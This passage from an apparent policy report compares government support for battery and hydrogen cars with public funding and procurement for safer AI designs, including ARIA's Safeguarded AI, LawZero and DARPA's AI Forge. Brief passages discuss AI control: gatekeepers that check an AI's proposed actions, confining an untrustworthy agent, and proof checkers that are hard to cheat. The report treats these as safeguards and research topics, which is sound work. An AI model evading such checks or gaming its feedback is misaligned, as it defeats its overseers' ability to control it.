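California's own market then grew quickly. Zero-emission vehicles made up 25% of new sales in 2023, according to CARB's *California Light-Duty Motor Vehicle Emission Control Timeline* (2026). The Daily Bruin (2025) reported that the share reached 29.1% in the third quarter of 2025, as buyers rushed to use a federal tax credit before it expired. The policy is still unsettled. The state's latest standards became optional in 2025, after the federal government challenged California's authority to set its own rules.

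### Norway and China

Norway kept supporting battery cars long enough for better models than the City Bee to arrive. By 2001 it had exempted them from its high purchase tax and from value-added tax, and it later let them use bus lanes. The maker of the City Bee, by then called Think, went bankrupt in 2011, but Norwegians continued to use the tax breaks to buy Nissans and Teslas. The niche that had seemed likely to confine battery cars grew into the world's most advanced market for them.

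Battery cars rose from about 3% of new cars in Norway in 2012 to 54% in 2020. They reached 98% in the first 11 months of 2026, according to Goodlede's *Over 20,000 new EVs* (2026). Frølich's *Rekordmåned* (2026) reports that Denmark has followed, with over 90% in November 2026.

Norway's success with electric cars has not automatically carried over to other vehicles. Only 44.9% of new vans were electric in August 2026 (Ackx, 2026, *Norway hits record 98.7% electric new cars in August*). The share for new lorries was 25% in the first 11 months of the year, and buyers can get grants for up to 60% of the extra cost (Øvrebø, 2026, *Hver fjerde nye lastebil elektrisk i år*).

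Norway is still withdrawing its support. The price limit for the tax exemption falls on 1 January 2027, and buyers rushed to order cars before then. Goodlede notes that sales surged and then dropped around earlier tax changes. Some of that pattern comes from people buying earlier than they otherwise would have, so sales later in 2027 will be better evidence of how much the exemption still matters.

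China supported both buyers and manufacturers. In 2009 it began subsidising electric vehicles in pilot cities, mainly for buses, taxis and other public fleets, and later extended the subsidies to private buyers. In 2017 it adopted a rule, partly modelled on California's, that made carmakers earn credits by producing electric cars. Battery cars and plug-in hybrids together rose from about 6% of new car sales in 2020 to nearly half in 2024.

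Norwegian car buyers now benefit from China's investment, much as countries worldwide benefited from cheaper solar panels. Chinese brands took 20.2% of new car registrations in Norway in November 2026, according to Haberler's *Çinli otomobil markaları Norveç'te kasımda araç tescillerinin yüzde 20,2'sini aldı* (2026). ABC Nyheter's *Sterk oppgang for elbiler i Tyskland* (2026) reports that Chinese brands also gained most from record electric sales in Germany that month.

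### Hydrogen cars

A hydrogen car runs on electricity from a fuel cell, which combines hydrogen with oxygen from the air. Drivers can refuel in minutes and travel far between stops. These were serious advantages when batteries were heavy and slow to charge.

By the early 2000s, many carmakers expected fuel cells to win. Ford's chairman predicted that they could replace the internal combustion engine, and the head of General Motors called them "the holy grail". In 2003 President George W. Bush proposed $1.2 billion for hydrogen research and said that the first car driven by a child born that year might run on hydrogen.

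The change in mood also showed in patents, which levelled off for battery cars in the late 1990s but kept rising for fuel-cell and hybrid cars. Hoogma and colleagues advised readers to look to people's expectations, rather than the results of experiments, for a sense of the future, and gave Ford's prediction as an example. Expectations were a poor guide in this case because they tended to favour whichever technology had not yet been sold widely enough to disappoint many customers.

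California began planning a "Hydrogen Highway" of filling stations in 2004, and from 2013 it set aside up to $20 million a year to open at least 100. CARB counted 10 stations in 2014, 45 in 2021 and more than 60 in 2023. By then the state had over 80,000 public and shared chargers for battery cars. The figures are not directly comparable because one hydrogen station can serve many cars a day, but most battery-car owners can also charge at home.

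Carmakers complained that energy companies and governments had not built the hydrogen stations that fuel-cell cars needed, according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet. Energy companies had little reason to build stations for so few cars. Shell closed its hydrogen stations for cars in California in 2024. By the end of that year, carmakers had sold or leased fewer than 20,000 fuel-cell cars in the United States.

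CARB had encountered a version of this problem in 1990, when it considered making fuel suppliers distribute minimum amounts of alternative fuels such as methanol. It dropped the idea after public comment and instead chose to require some filling stations to offer a fuel once annual sales of vehicles that used it reached 20,000. But sales were unlikely to reach that level while drivers had nowhere to refuel. CARB had never planned such a requirement for electricity, because it thought home charging was better than central filling stations.

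### What made the difference

The table compares battery and hydrogen cars with Praxitèle, which also needed a network of stations.

| | Battery cars | Hydrogen cars | Praxitèle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component improved by another market | Batteries, through electronics and hybrids | No market of similar size for fuel cells | Batteries, but too late for the project |
| Infrastructure needed before the first sale | Often only a socket at home | A network of filling stations | Rental stations across the town |
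| Policy | Wavering in California, steadier in Norway | Long-running support, but too few stations | One temporary project |
| Shared learning | Weak in the 1990s, much stronger once hybrids sold well | A partnership in California from 1999 | No system for passing on lessons |
| Reason to want the product | Quiet, quick and cheap to run | Fast refuelling, where stations existed | A useful extra for residents, most of whom had no car |

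Battery cars benefited most from better components and from needing little infrastructure at first. These advantages reinforced each other. As batteries improved, more drivers could rely on charging at home, and hydrogen's longer range became less valuable.

Steady policy does not seem to explain why battery cars succeeded where other supported vehicles failed. California changed its rules repeatedly, and battery cars still succeeded there, although support elsewhere helped keep the market alive. Hydrogen cars had public support for two decades without comparable success. Shared learning does not explain the difference either, since carmakers and officials in California had been working together on fuel cells since 1999. Steady policy and shared learning may still both be necessary, and three cases are too few to separate the causes.

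Enthusiastic users helped battery cars survive their worst years. When CARB reviewed the mandate in September 2000, it received thousands of letters from people who already drove zero-emission cars. But Peugeot-Citroën had found that such drivers were unusual. Their enthusiasm was good evidence that some people would enjoy an electric car, but not that most would buy one at the price and range then available.

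### Early signs of a failing niche

Several of the problems were visible years before the projects closed or the cars disappeared from sale. An official could check for five signs:

- **Each project starts again.** Organisers do not use the results of earlier projects, and nobody has arranged a successor before the money runs out.
- **Firms with a stake in the old technology are in charge.** On Rügen, carmakers could satisfy themselves that battery cars were unpromising without exploring new ways to use them.
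- **Satisfied testers do not lead to sales.** If people outside the trial will not buy the product, praise from the participants says little about the market.
- **The cost or performance gap is not closing.** Hoogma and colleagues argue that a niche technology must improve faster than the established one. If no other industry is improving its main component, public money may have to do all the work.
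- **The infrastructure falls behind its own schedule.** Carmakers and fuel suppliers then wait for one another, and the promised date for a mass market keeps moving.

In 2002, battery cars showed most of these signs. Their trials had led to few sales, carmakers were losing interest and California was retreating. An official who applied the list mechanically would have abandoned them just as electronics manufacturers were making batteries better and cheaper. Hydrogen cars had more support from carmakers but no comparable source of improvement. The outlook for a product's main component therefore deserves more weight than the industry's enthusiasm. If that component is improving but the other signs are bad, a government can stop funding large demonstrations and keep a small research programme going until the product is worth testing again.

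For AI, officials could ask whether hospitals outside a trial of an interpretable model would buy it, and whether its developers are independent enough to report that it works better than the dominant approach. They could also compare its cost and performance with those of leading systems every few months. A design that needs its own chips would face a problem like hydrogen's, while one that works with existing chips and hospital software would be closer to a car that charges at home. A funder could soon check whether LawZero's guardrails arrive in 2027 as planned, and whether companies that did not take part in the tests want to pay for them.

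## What happened when governments funded alternative AI designs?

Governments have funded alternative kinds of AI since at least 1982, when Japan began a ten-year programme to build computers around logic. Ordinary computers overtook those machines. A British programme for AI with mathematical guarantees dropped part of its plan in 2025 for a similar reason. Canada and Germany promised money for LawZero's non-agentic design only in September 2026, so it is too early to judge the results.

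### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry set up an institute called ICOT to develop "fifth-generation" computers. The first four generations had differed mainly in their components, from vacuum tubes to dense microchips. Ordinary computers follow a list of instructions, mostly one at a time, but the fifth generation was meant to draw conclusions from facts and rules, with many processors working at once. The ministry hoped the new machines would translate languages, hold conversations and give expert advice.

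ICOT based its work on logic programming. A programmer might state that Aiko is Ken's parent, that Ken is Yui's parent, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent. If a user asks for Yui's grandparent, the machine finds that Ken is Yui's parent, then that Aiko is Ken's parent, and returns "Aiko". Each application of a rule counts as one logical inference. Computers of the early 1980s performed roughly 10,000 to 100,000 inferences a second, and ICOT aimed for 100 million to 1 billion.

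The ministry's goal was industrial leadership, not safety. But a person can follow every step of such a program, so the design would have been interpretable by today's standards.

The government spent about ¥54 billion, or more than $400 million. Large electronics companies lent researchers to ICOT and built its machines. By 1992 they had produced several parallel computers, the largest with 512 processors, and had reached the lower end of the speed target. ICOT also had an operating system, a theorem prover and a program that reasoned about legal cases.

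Andrew Pollack reported in the New York Times in June 1992 that the project had not produced technology Japan's computer industry wanted, and that the Japanese government was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners.

One reason was that ordinary computers improved so quickly. A huge market for personal computers and workstations paid for improvements to standard microprocessors, whose performance rose by about 50% a year from the mid-1980s. At that rate, a specialised machine that starts out ten times as fast as an ordinary one, and whose design stays the same, is only about twice as fast after four years and loses its lead before the end of the sixth. ICOT could update its designs, but it had far fewer customers to pay for each update. By the late 1980s, ordinary workstations ran logic programs about as fast as ICOT's own single-user machines, and they also ran everyone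 else's software.

The applications also turned out to need knowledge of language and the world more than faster inference. To translate a newspaper article, a logic machine needs rules for grammar, idiom and a great deal of everyday knowledge, and people had to write them by hand. ICOT could therefore meet its hardware target without coming close to building a machine that could hold a conversation. Machine translation improved later, when programs learned from large collections of text.

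In a two-year follow-up to the project, researchers wrote software to run ICOT's programming language on ordinary computers. This gave the language a chance of attracting users, but only after the money for special machines had run out.

Japan's plans also alarmed its competitors. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that the United States could lose its lead in computing. Britain and the United States both started large computing programmes that year. A government that backs an alternative may therefore cause other governments to spend more on the designs they prefer.

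The hardware part of this history applies only loosely to today's safer designs. Scientist AI and Steerling-8B are neural networks and can use the same chips as their rivals, so they benefit from each new generation of hardware. ICOT's commitment to a single approach is more relevant. The institute chose logic programming at the outset and kept to it for a decade, while researchers elsewhere were developing some of the methods that later succeeded.

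### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The closest modern test is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the British research agency ARIA. It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, who had helped write the main proposal for AI with mathematical guarantees. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Nora Ammann, the programme's current director, explains its two original aims in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026. ARIA would first show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It would then use that success to build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's proposed actions against a proof of safety.

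The demonstrations were what transitions researchers call a fit-and-conform strategy, in which industries would adopt the product because it worked. The gatekeeper was a stretch-and-transform strategy, since it would have changed the rules for every developer, including those with no interest in proofs.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme had three parts. Mathematicians and programmers would build the tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. A machine-learning team would develop AI that could use them, and other teams would apply the result in industry. The archived calls on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describe an £18 million award for the machine-learning work, to go to one non-profit with strong governance and security. Up to five teams received funding for three and a half months to write full proposals. Industrial uses under consideration included energy networks, clinical trials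 and telecommunications.

#### The decision to stop

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part in November 2025, before choosing a winner. Dalrymple explained why in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Each leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and outside tests by METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, were consistent with this. He now expected commercial developers to supply many of the abilities the award was meant to create, so a dedicated team would add much less than when the programme began.

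Dalrymple already thought ARIA would probably reject all the applicants. When he mentioned this to a colleague, ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised this was possible so close to the deadline, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

ARIA then cancelled the next round of industrial projects and turned to cybersecurity, though existing projects could finish. It had wanted to show that companies could offer powerful AI through controlled access, which would be much less risky than selling open access to a general-purpose chatbot. This depended partly on the hypothesis that developers might hold back AI with dangerous uses. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* overview, rapid progress had disproved this hypothesis. Customers who can already buy unrestricted access have less reason to accept controls.

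The May 2026 plan moved the £18 million, almost a third of the budget, into the mathematical tools. Ammann also judged that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely and made society's resilience to AI the new priority.

#### What the programme does now

The new tools are designed for AI agents. A person writes a mathematical statement of what a piece of software must always or never do. AI agents then write the software and a proof that it meets the statement, and a small, separate program checks the proof. The agents don't need to be reliable, because the checker rejects faulty proofs.

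Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems or air traffic control centres. If the firewall had to block every message without a valid signature, engineers could test it with a million unsigned messages, but an attacker might find an untested one that gets through. A proof would cover every possible message, as long as the model behind it is accurate.

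Government funding for formally verified software has worked before on a smaller scale. DARPA's HACMS programme used such software, and its components withstood sustained attack by expert testers, including on a helicopter with people aboard. The obstacle was labour, because the effort needed for a proof has historically risen steeply as systems get larger. ARIA is betting that AI agents can now do most of that work. Under its latest funding call, teams build security software in eight-week cycles, and a separate group tries to break each product.

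#### A niche overtaken, or a better role?

ARIA planned to fund a special kind of AI, but one reading of this history is that commercial developers using the dominant approach made it redundant before the work had properly started. The programme also lost its most ambitious aim, a gatekeeper that all developers would have had to use. The gatekeeper would have limited what the dominant approach could do, whereas developers can ignore verification tools.

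On the other reading, ARIA found a better role alongside the dominant approach. Proof checking takes less work as commercial models get better at writing proofs, so the programme now benefits from its rivals' spending. At ICOT, by contrast, every improvement in ordinary computers made its machines less attractive. Dalrymple also expects AI companies to want the tools for training. A proof checker gives a model feedback that is hard to cheat, since a proof has to cover all cases, not just the ones in a test.

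Both readings seem right about different parts of the programme. Safeguarded AI has been overtaken as an attempt to change how companies release powerful AI, but it is in a stronger position than before as a source of tools. In Sandbrink and colleagues' terms, it was close to a substitute technology and has moved towards being a defensive one.

However, it was never a complete alternative. Ammann describes the £18 million as money for "ML fine-tuning", or further training of an existing model. The cancellation is therefore weaker evidence about a design that starts from scratch, such as Scientist AI. Companies were always likely to get better at writing proofs, which are useful for mathematics and software, but they have much less reason to build a system that has no goals and sometimes declines to answer.

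Stopping early was probably good management. ARIA changed course within about a year and a half and kept the money for something more promising, much as strategic niche management recommends. But a funder who gives up whenever the dominant approach improves will never support an alternative for long, and would have dropped battery cars in the 1990s. A better test is whether the alternative still offers something the dominant approach is unlikely to supply. In the case of AI that writes proofs, ARIA had good grounds to think it did not.

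The programme's next difficulty will be the end of its funding. The tools will be open-source, and Ammann hopes their most important uses will come from other people after 2027. The revised plan lists maintenance, documentation and governance among the questions still to settle. If a power company or software firm that never received ARIA's money adopted the tools, that would be good evidence that the niche had worked.

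### LawZero's money from Canada and Germany

LawZero is a more direct test of public support for an alternative, because its design would remove the pursuit of goals, a central feature of the dominant approach. It started with donations, which The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* puts at US$30 million when LawZero launched in June 2025 and more than US$35 million after a Gates Foundation grant that August. The grant was for safety benchmarks and algorithms, and LawZero (2025) said the work could also help with drug discovery.

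In July 2026 the chip maker Nvidia donated computing resources for training and testing parts of Scientist AI. LawZero (2026) did not state their value. The donation is weak evidence that Nvidia favours an alternative to the dominant approach, since the company can sell chips to developers of both.

Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million in funding on 16 September 2026. The ministers responsible had signed a joint declaration on AI that February, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026).

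The money will pay for a larger research team and a great deal of computing power, Fortin (2026) reports in *Canada et Allemagne misent jusqu'à 300 M$ sur l'IA de Yoshua Bengio*. Two Canadian companies, Hypertec and 5C, will help provide the computers, and LawZero will open an office in Berlin. LawZero hopes to use Scientist AI for guardrails, scientific discovery, and research on AI risks.

#### How much the money can buy

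At C$1.40 to the US dollar, C$300 million is about US$214 million, roughly six times what LawZero had raised from donors by August 2025. But building a single leading AI system can cost that much or more, and LawZero also has to pay its staff, prepare a new kind of dataset and run experiments, some of which will fail. It can probably test its design at a useful scale, but it is unlikely to match the largest commercial systems with this money alone.

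The timing of funding also matters. Ben Cottier, Robi Rahman and colleagues estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) that the cost of training leading systems had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If that continued, funding that covers half of a leading training run today would cover less than a tenth of one in two years. Paying all the money upfront would avoid this, but would make it harder to stop if the research went badly.

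The phrase "up to" allows for payment in stages, but Fortin's article does not mention a payment schedule, any milestones or how the two countries would split the funding. When Ottawa first promised support, LawZero could not say how much it was seeking, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*.

Useful milestones would be fairly easy to write. If the Predictor gives each of 1,000 varied statements a probability of 0.05, about 50 should be true. A funder could check this on questions whose answers LawZero had not seen. It could also compare the guardrail with an ordinary language model doing the same job, counting the harmful actions each missed and the harmless ones each blocked. If the ordinary model did just as well at lower cost, the main commercial argument for Scientist AI would be much weaker.

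Neither test would show that the Predictor has no hidden goals. Larger versions would need separate checks, for example for errors that happen to favour one real-world outcome. But the governments could at least use the simpler tests to find out whether they were paying for a working product.

#### Independence and national interest

*Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026), an article in the Canadian outlet BetaKit, notes that LawZero chose to be a non-profit partly to protect itself from market and government pressure. Two governments may now supply most of its budget. This need not compromise the research, but LawZero might find it harder to publish a disappointing result just before asking for more money. Independent testing would help, as would a promise from the governments to fund some further work even if the first version failed.

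The governments have reasons besides safety for their support. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the investment would strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity", meaning its ability to develop AI without depending on foreign companies. These other motives could make the support last longer, much as jobs and exports helped protect Danish wind power. They could also lead ministers to count a new data centre as a success even if Scientist AI turned out to be no safer than its rivals.

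### America's AI Forge

The United States has taken a different route with AI Forge, which DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced in June 2026. It pays universities to research interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. This work is meant to help people understand what AI systems do, keep the systems within their instructions, and protect them from deliberate attack.

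DARPA's *AI Forge*, the programme's guide for researchers, argues that companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate profit. That market failure could also justify support for an alternative design. But DARPA wants to reduce the risk of the research so that the leading AI companies will invest in it themselves. Eight of those companies helped choose the research questions at a workshop in January 2026, along with officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies.

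One question is how to work out why an AI agent failed after a long series of actions, without access to its inner workings. Another is how to confine an agent that may be untrustworthy while still letting it do useful work. Constant checking would slow the agent down, so DARPA suggests requiring approval only for high-stakes actions and reviewing the rest later.

These projects would improve the dominant approach, and in places they accept its riskier features. DARPA holds that the military benefits of systems that keep learning during use outweigh the dangers, so it asks researchers to make such systems secure. A programme for safer alternatives might have examined whether a system with fixed abilities could do the job.

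One of the control questions comes closer to a change of design. DARPA wants models that recognise the limits of their own competence and ask a person for help when the stakes are high. It suggests building a measure of uncertainty into the model itself, because it says safety software around the model will not be enough. The result might resemble part of Scientist AI, but the system would still pursue goals.

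The size and length of the awards also favour work on existing systems. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* described projects costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more and lasting up to a year. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* gives a first-round limit of $1.5 million per project, excluding computing costs. Researchers will access advanced models through cloud services. A university team could study a commercial model within 12 months, but it would struggle to develop a new kind of model and train it at scale.

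The programme has some of the features that helped Danish wind power. Teams must demonstrate their results to its governing council, and their work should normally be open-source so that others can use it. New calls with updated questions should come about every six months, and unsuccessful teams can revise their ideas and try again. DARPA reported nearly 130 responses from universities. In August 2026 the programme's website listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects, so there were no results to judge.

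### Other public programmes

Much of the other public money for AI safety also goes to the dominant approach. Canada, for instance, joined Britain in funding alignment research (Government of Canada, 2025) a year before it backed LawZero. Canada is supporting both approaches, which makes sense if nobody can yet tell which will work.

Budgets for "safe AI" can be hard to interpret. Hesse (2026) reported in *Bundesregierung* in October that €250 million from the German government was for "sichere KI". *Sicher* means both "safe" and "secure", so the phrase could cover protection against hackers as well as new designs. The figure alone is not evidence of support for alternative designs.

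Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, SPRIND, runs competitions in which it funds several teams at once and a jury decides after each stage which should continue. It has used this method for unconventional computing hardware. A similar competition for safer AI might give small grants to five teams, then larger grants to the best two. That would be less vulnerable to one bad choice than ICOT's plan was, though each team would have less money and might need years to produce anything a jury could compare.

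### How the programmes compare

The table compares the four main programmes. The column on protection describes what public money shelters from ordinary competition.

| | Money | Duration | What is protected | Expected users | Planned end to protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | About ¥54 billion | 1982–1992, then a two-year sequel | A complete design, including its hardware and programming language | Japanese computer makers | Yes, but few users were ready to take over |
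| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Mid-2024 to late 2027 | At first a guarded form of AI, now verification tools | Operators of critical systems, software firms and AI companies | Yes, with later maintenance still undecided |
| LawZero | Up to C$300 million in public money, plus donations | Funding announced in September 2026; no end date in Fortin's article | A non-agentic design and the organisation developing it | At first, companies that use AI agents | None in Fortin's article |
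| AI Forge | Up to $1.5 million per project in the first round, plus computing | 12 months per project | University research on interpretability, control and robustness | AI companies and national security agencies | Yes, when companies take up the research |

An end date for protection does little good unless somebody wants the product by then. ICOT finished roughly on schedule and had to give its software away. AI Forge has the clearest route out of protection because its likely users helped choose the problems. Those users would also have to change the least, which is the paradox Smith described.

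LawZero has the harder task of creating demand for a system that does less. Selling guardrails first would give it customers who want to keep their agents. But it might then end up in a supporting role, as Safeguarded AI did, and its funders might stop asking whether the Predictor could replace an agent in some uses. They could guard against this by reserving part of the money for trials of the Predictor on its own, for instance with scientists who want to compare hypotheses and don't need a system that acts for them.

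All four programmes give public money mainly to the people developing the technology. Danish and German support for wind power also went to turbine buyers, giving them a reason to choose wind before it was competitive. A hospital or power company that wanted one of these safer AI systems would still have to pay the extra cost itself.

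## Can government purchasing create a market for safer AI?

Governments can help cover the extra cost of safer AI by buying it themselves. This works best where the public sector is the main customer, as it is for weapons software or the programs courts use to assess defendants. It is much harder with general-purpose AI, because the leading companies have many other customers and have sold access to American agencies for as little as $0.42. A purchase pays only for a product that exists, unlike a research grant. It also requires no new power over private users, as a rule for them would.

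### How a buyer can steer design

Suppose a public hospital service wants software that reads chest X-rays and explains its findings. It could write a specification, which sets the minimum requirements for every bid. For instance, the software might have to mark the part of the image that each finding is based on. This excludes systems that cannot do so, but if the requirements are too strict, nobody will bid.

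The hospital service could instead give preference points. Suppose it awards up to 90 points for accuracy and price and 10 for readable reasoning. An opaque system that scores 82 and 0 would lose to an interpretable one that scores 75 and 10. If readable reasoning were worth only 5 points, the opaque system would win.

Contract terms apply after the sale, so the hospital service could make the supplier report failures, allow outside testing, and correct faults or lose the contract.

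All of these tools work best when a suitable product already exists. An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist, if it meets a stated specification. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to vaccines against pneumococcal disease for poorer countries. Manufacturers received $7 for each early dose and agreed to supply later ones for no more than $3.50. The countries had to request the vaccine and pay part of the cost, so manufacturers earned nothing from doses that nobody wanted. But suitable vaccines were already close to market, so the case is better evidence that a commitment can expand production than that it can lead to an invention.

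### What a commitment would cost

Suppose a company needs $500 million to develop an interpretable model and expects $100 million in profit from private customers. It is $400 million short. If it keeps 40% of each sale after paying to run the model and support its users, the government has to promise to buy $1 billion worth:

Purchases needed = (development cost − expected private profit) ÷ profit margin

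The company will want a larger promise if the model might not work. If the model has a 50% chance of success and earns nothing if it fails, the company needs $1 billion in profit when it succeeds to cover its costs on average. Private customers would supply $100 million of that, so the government would have to promise to buy $2.25 billion worth to supply the other $900 million.

| Profit margin | Purchases needed if success is certain | Purchases needed with a 50% chance of success |
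|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 40% | $1 billion | $2.25 billion |
| 60% | $0.67 billion | $1.5 billion |

The main attraction of this method is that the government owes nothing if the model fails. But competition makes it more expensive. If two companies succeed and split $1 billion in sales, each earns $200 million from the government and at most $100 million from private customers. Neither recovers its $500 million, so both might decide not to start.

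These sums are large compared with what agencies have spent on AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a July 2025 agreement between the US Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worth up to $200 million over two years. The department signed agreements with the same maximum value with Google, OpenAI and xAI that summer, so the four together were worth at most $800 million, less than the $1 billion in the example. Researchers at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, counted about $675 million in federal commitments under AI contracts in the year to August 2023. Spending has grown since then, but it covers many kinds of AI.

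The US government could afford the promise, since it spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology. Finding $1 billion worth of work for the model is harder. If agencies would otherwise have spent $900 million on ordinary AI for the same work, the safer model costs them only $100 million extra, but if they have no use for it, the whole $1 billion is a subsidy.

The specification is also hard to write in advance. A model that matches the best systems of 2026 might look obsolete when it arrives in 2029, but a company can hardly promise to match the best systems of that year. A commitment would be easier to design for a narrow task with stable requirements, such as finding a certain share of tumours in a set of scans.

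### The Ada requirement

In the 1970s the US Defense Department's software used about 450 programming languages. The department developed a language called Ada to replace many of them and make software more reliable. Suppose a program keeps a list of ten radar targets and a faulty instruction tries to read the eleventh. An Ada program normally stops and reports an error, whereas a program in the popular language C may read whatever comes next in memory and carry on.

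The US Department of Defense required the programming language Ada for new software from 1987. A 1990 law also required it wherever it was cost-effective, unless a designated official granted an exemption. According to the National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997), a review requested by the department, many projects ignored the waiver process.

The larger problem was that the department could increasingly buy the software it needed. Companies sold databases, networking software and user interfaces, but these were mostly written in other languages and often had no ready-made connections to Ada. The connections were not especially hard to write, but commercial products changed so quickly that it was difficult to keep Ada programs compatible with them. The National Research Council thought many companies chose C or C++ mainly for the available tools and skills, even when their own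 technical evaluation might have favoured Ada.

Ada did much better in weapon systems, where there was little commercial development. The department had more than 50 million lines of Ada in these systems, and the reviewers judged that the language produced better software at a lower lifetime cost. They admitted that the data were incomplete and that they had relied partly on expert judgement.

The reviewers advised the department to keep its Ada requirement for weapons and other warfighting software and drop it elsewhere. Nextgov's *Report suggests DOD limit Ada use* (1996) called the existing rule "often unpopular". The reviewers also wanted the department to spend about $15 million a year on Ada's tools and users, or else drop the requirement completely. They expected Ada to become a minor language without this money, because commercial demand would not sustain it.

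The department was already planning to end its investment in Ada. In April 1997 Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary of defense who had asked for the review, ended the requirement to use Ada for weapons as well as for office software (Paige 1997, *Use of the Ada Programming Language*). Engineers still had to consider Ada, but they no longer needed a waiver to choose another language.

### The Orange Book

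The Defense Department also tried to create a market for secure operating systems. In 1983 its computer security centre published a set of ratings known as the Orange Book. They ran from D, for minimal protection, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1.

A C2 system gave each user a separate login, controlled who could open each file, and recorded what people did. A B1 system also labelled information by its classification and stopped programs from copying secrets into unclassified files. For an A1 rating, the developer had to prove mathematically that the design met its security policy. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI propose similar proofs today.

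A 1987 federal policy called for computers to have C2 protection within five years if their users were not all allowed to see the same information. Agencies could make exceptions, and many bought unrated products.

Evaluation could take years, so a company was often selling a newer version by the time the old one received its rating. Microsoft's Windows NT 3.5 earned a C2 rating in 1995, but only for a computer with no network connection, at a time when offices were connecting their computers to networks.

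The market for systems with the highest ratings was tiny. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation spent much of the 1980s on a system meant to reach A1, then cancelled it in 1990, expecting too few sales. By the end of the decade, governments were replacing the Orange Book with the Common Criteria, an international scheme in which suppliers had more say over which security claims evaluators tested.

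The lower ratings had more influence. Microsoft designed Windows NT with one of them, C2, in mind. Ordinary companies also wanted separate logins, file permissions and records of use, but few wanted to pay for mathematical proofs. Government demand therefore made commercial products slightly more secure, in ways that private customers already wanted.

### Memory-safe languages

C and C++ are still common, and programs written in them contain the kind of memory error Ada was designed to catch. Attackers can use such errors to steal data or take over a computer. Memory-safe languages, such as Rust, prevent most of these errors automatically.

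Microsoft reported in 2019 that about 70% of the security vulnerabilities it fixed each year were memory errors. Google found a similar share among the serious flaws in its Chrome browser. Google started writing much of the new code for its Android phone software in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code alone. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024.

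The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so that share did not fall just because other flaws became more common. The new languages may not have caused all of the decline, because Google made other security improvements during those years.

The US government has promoted memory safety mostly through advice. In 2024 the White House urged developers to adopt memory-safe languages. The federal cybersecurity agency and the FBI then asked makers of existing products to publish a plan for dealing with memory errors by 1 January 2026. The request was voluntary and exempted products whose support would end before 2030.

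| | Rule | Dates | Exemptions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Defense Department software had to use the language | 1987–1997 | Waivers, which many projects did not bother to request | Lasting use in weapons, little elsewhere |
| Orange Book | Many shared government computers had to offer C2 protection | Ratings from 1983; C2 due by 1992 | Agencies could make exceptions | Basic features spread, but few customers bought the highest ratings |
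| Memory-safe languages | Official advice, with no general purchasing requirement | Mainly since 2022 | Products near the end of their life | Growing commercial use and fewer memory errors in Android |

Ada and systems with the highest Orange Book ratings lost to commercial products because the government wanted something most other customers would not pay for. Rust, by contrast, prevents many of the memory errors that cost software companies money and damage their reputations. Companies pay for Rust's tools, so the language does not depend on a defence budget. Developers can also add it to an existing C program one part at a time.

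Old code is also becoming less of a reason for buyers to stay with an unsafe language, because it is getting cheaper to translate. In 1997 the National Research Council found no quick or cheap way to translate the department's Ada programs into other languages. AI agents can now do much of this work, and in 2024 DARPA announced a programme to automate translation from C to Rust. People still have to test the result, because a translation can introduce new mistakes or preserve old ones.

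Agents could help a hospital change AI suppliers in the same way, by rewriting the software that connects its records to the model. Turning an opaque neural network into an interpretable one is much harder, because there is no readable code to translate.

### Conditions on the AI that agencies buy

The US government already sets conditions on how its language models behave. In December 2025, White House budget director Russell Vought issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which told agencies to buy only models that meet two principles. Models must be truthful about facts and acknowledge uncertainty, and developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

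Suppliers have to provide an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model's training and risks, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. An agency can ask for more, such as the results of bias tests. If a supplier breaks the principles and refuses to correct the problem, the agency can end the contract.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing procedures. In a letter that May, the Department of Energy (2026) said agencies "must enforce" the principles when they buy language models. M-26-04 exempts national security systems and models under free, open-source licences. It expires after two years unless the budget director extends it.

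In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) supports the memorandum's aims but criticises its enforcement. Suppliers can test their own models, and agencies have to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", although most leading developers already have such contracts. Hickok also objects that complaints usually go to the supplier. The memorandum partly addresses this by directing agencies to set up their own process for staff to report violations.

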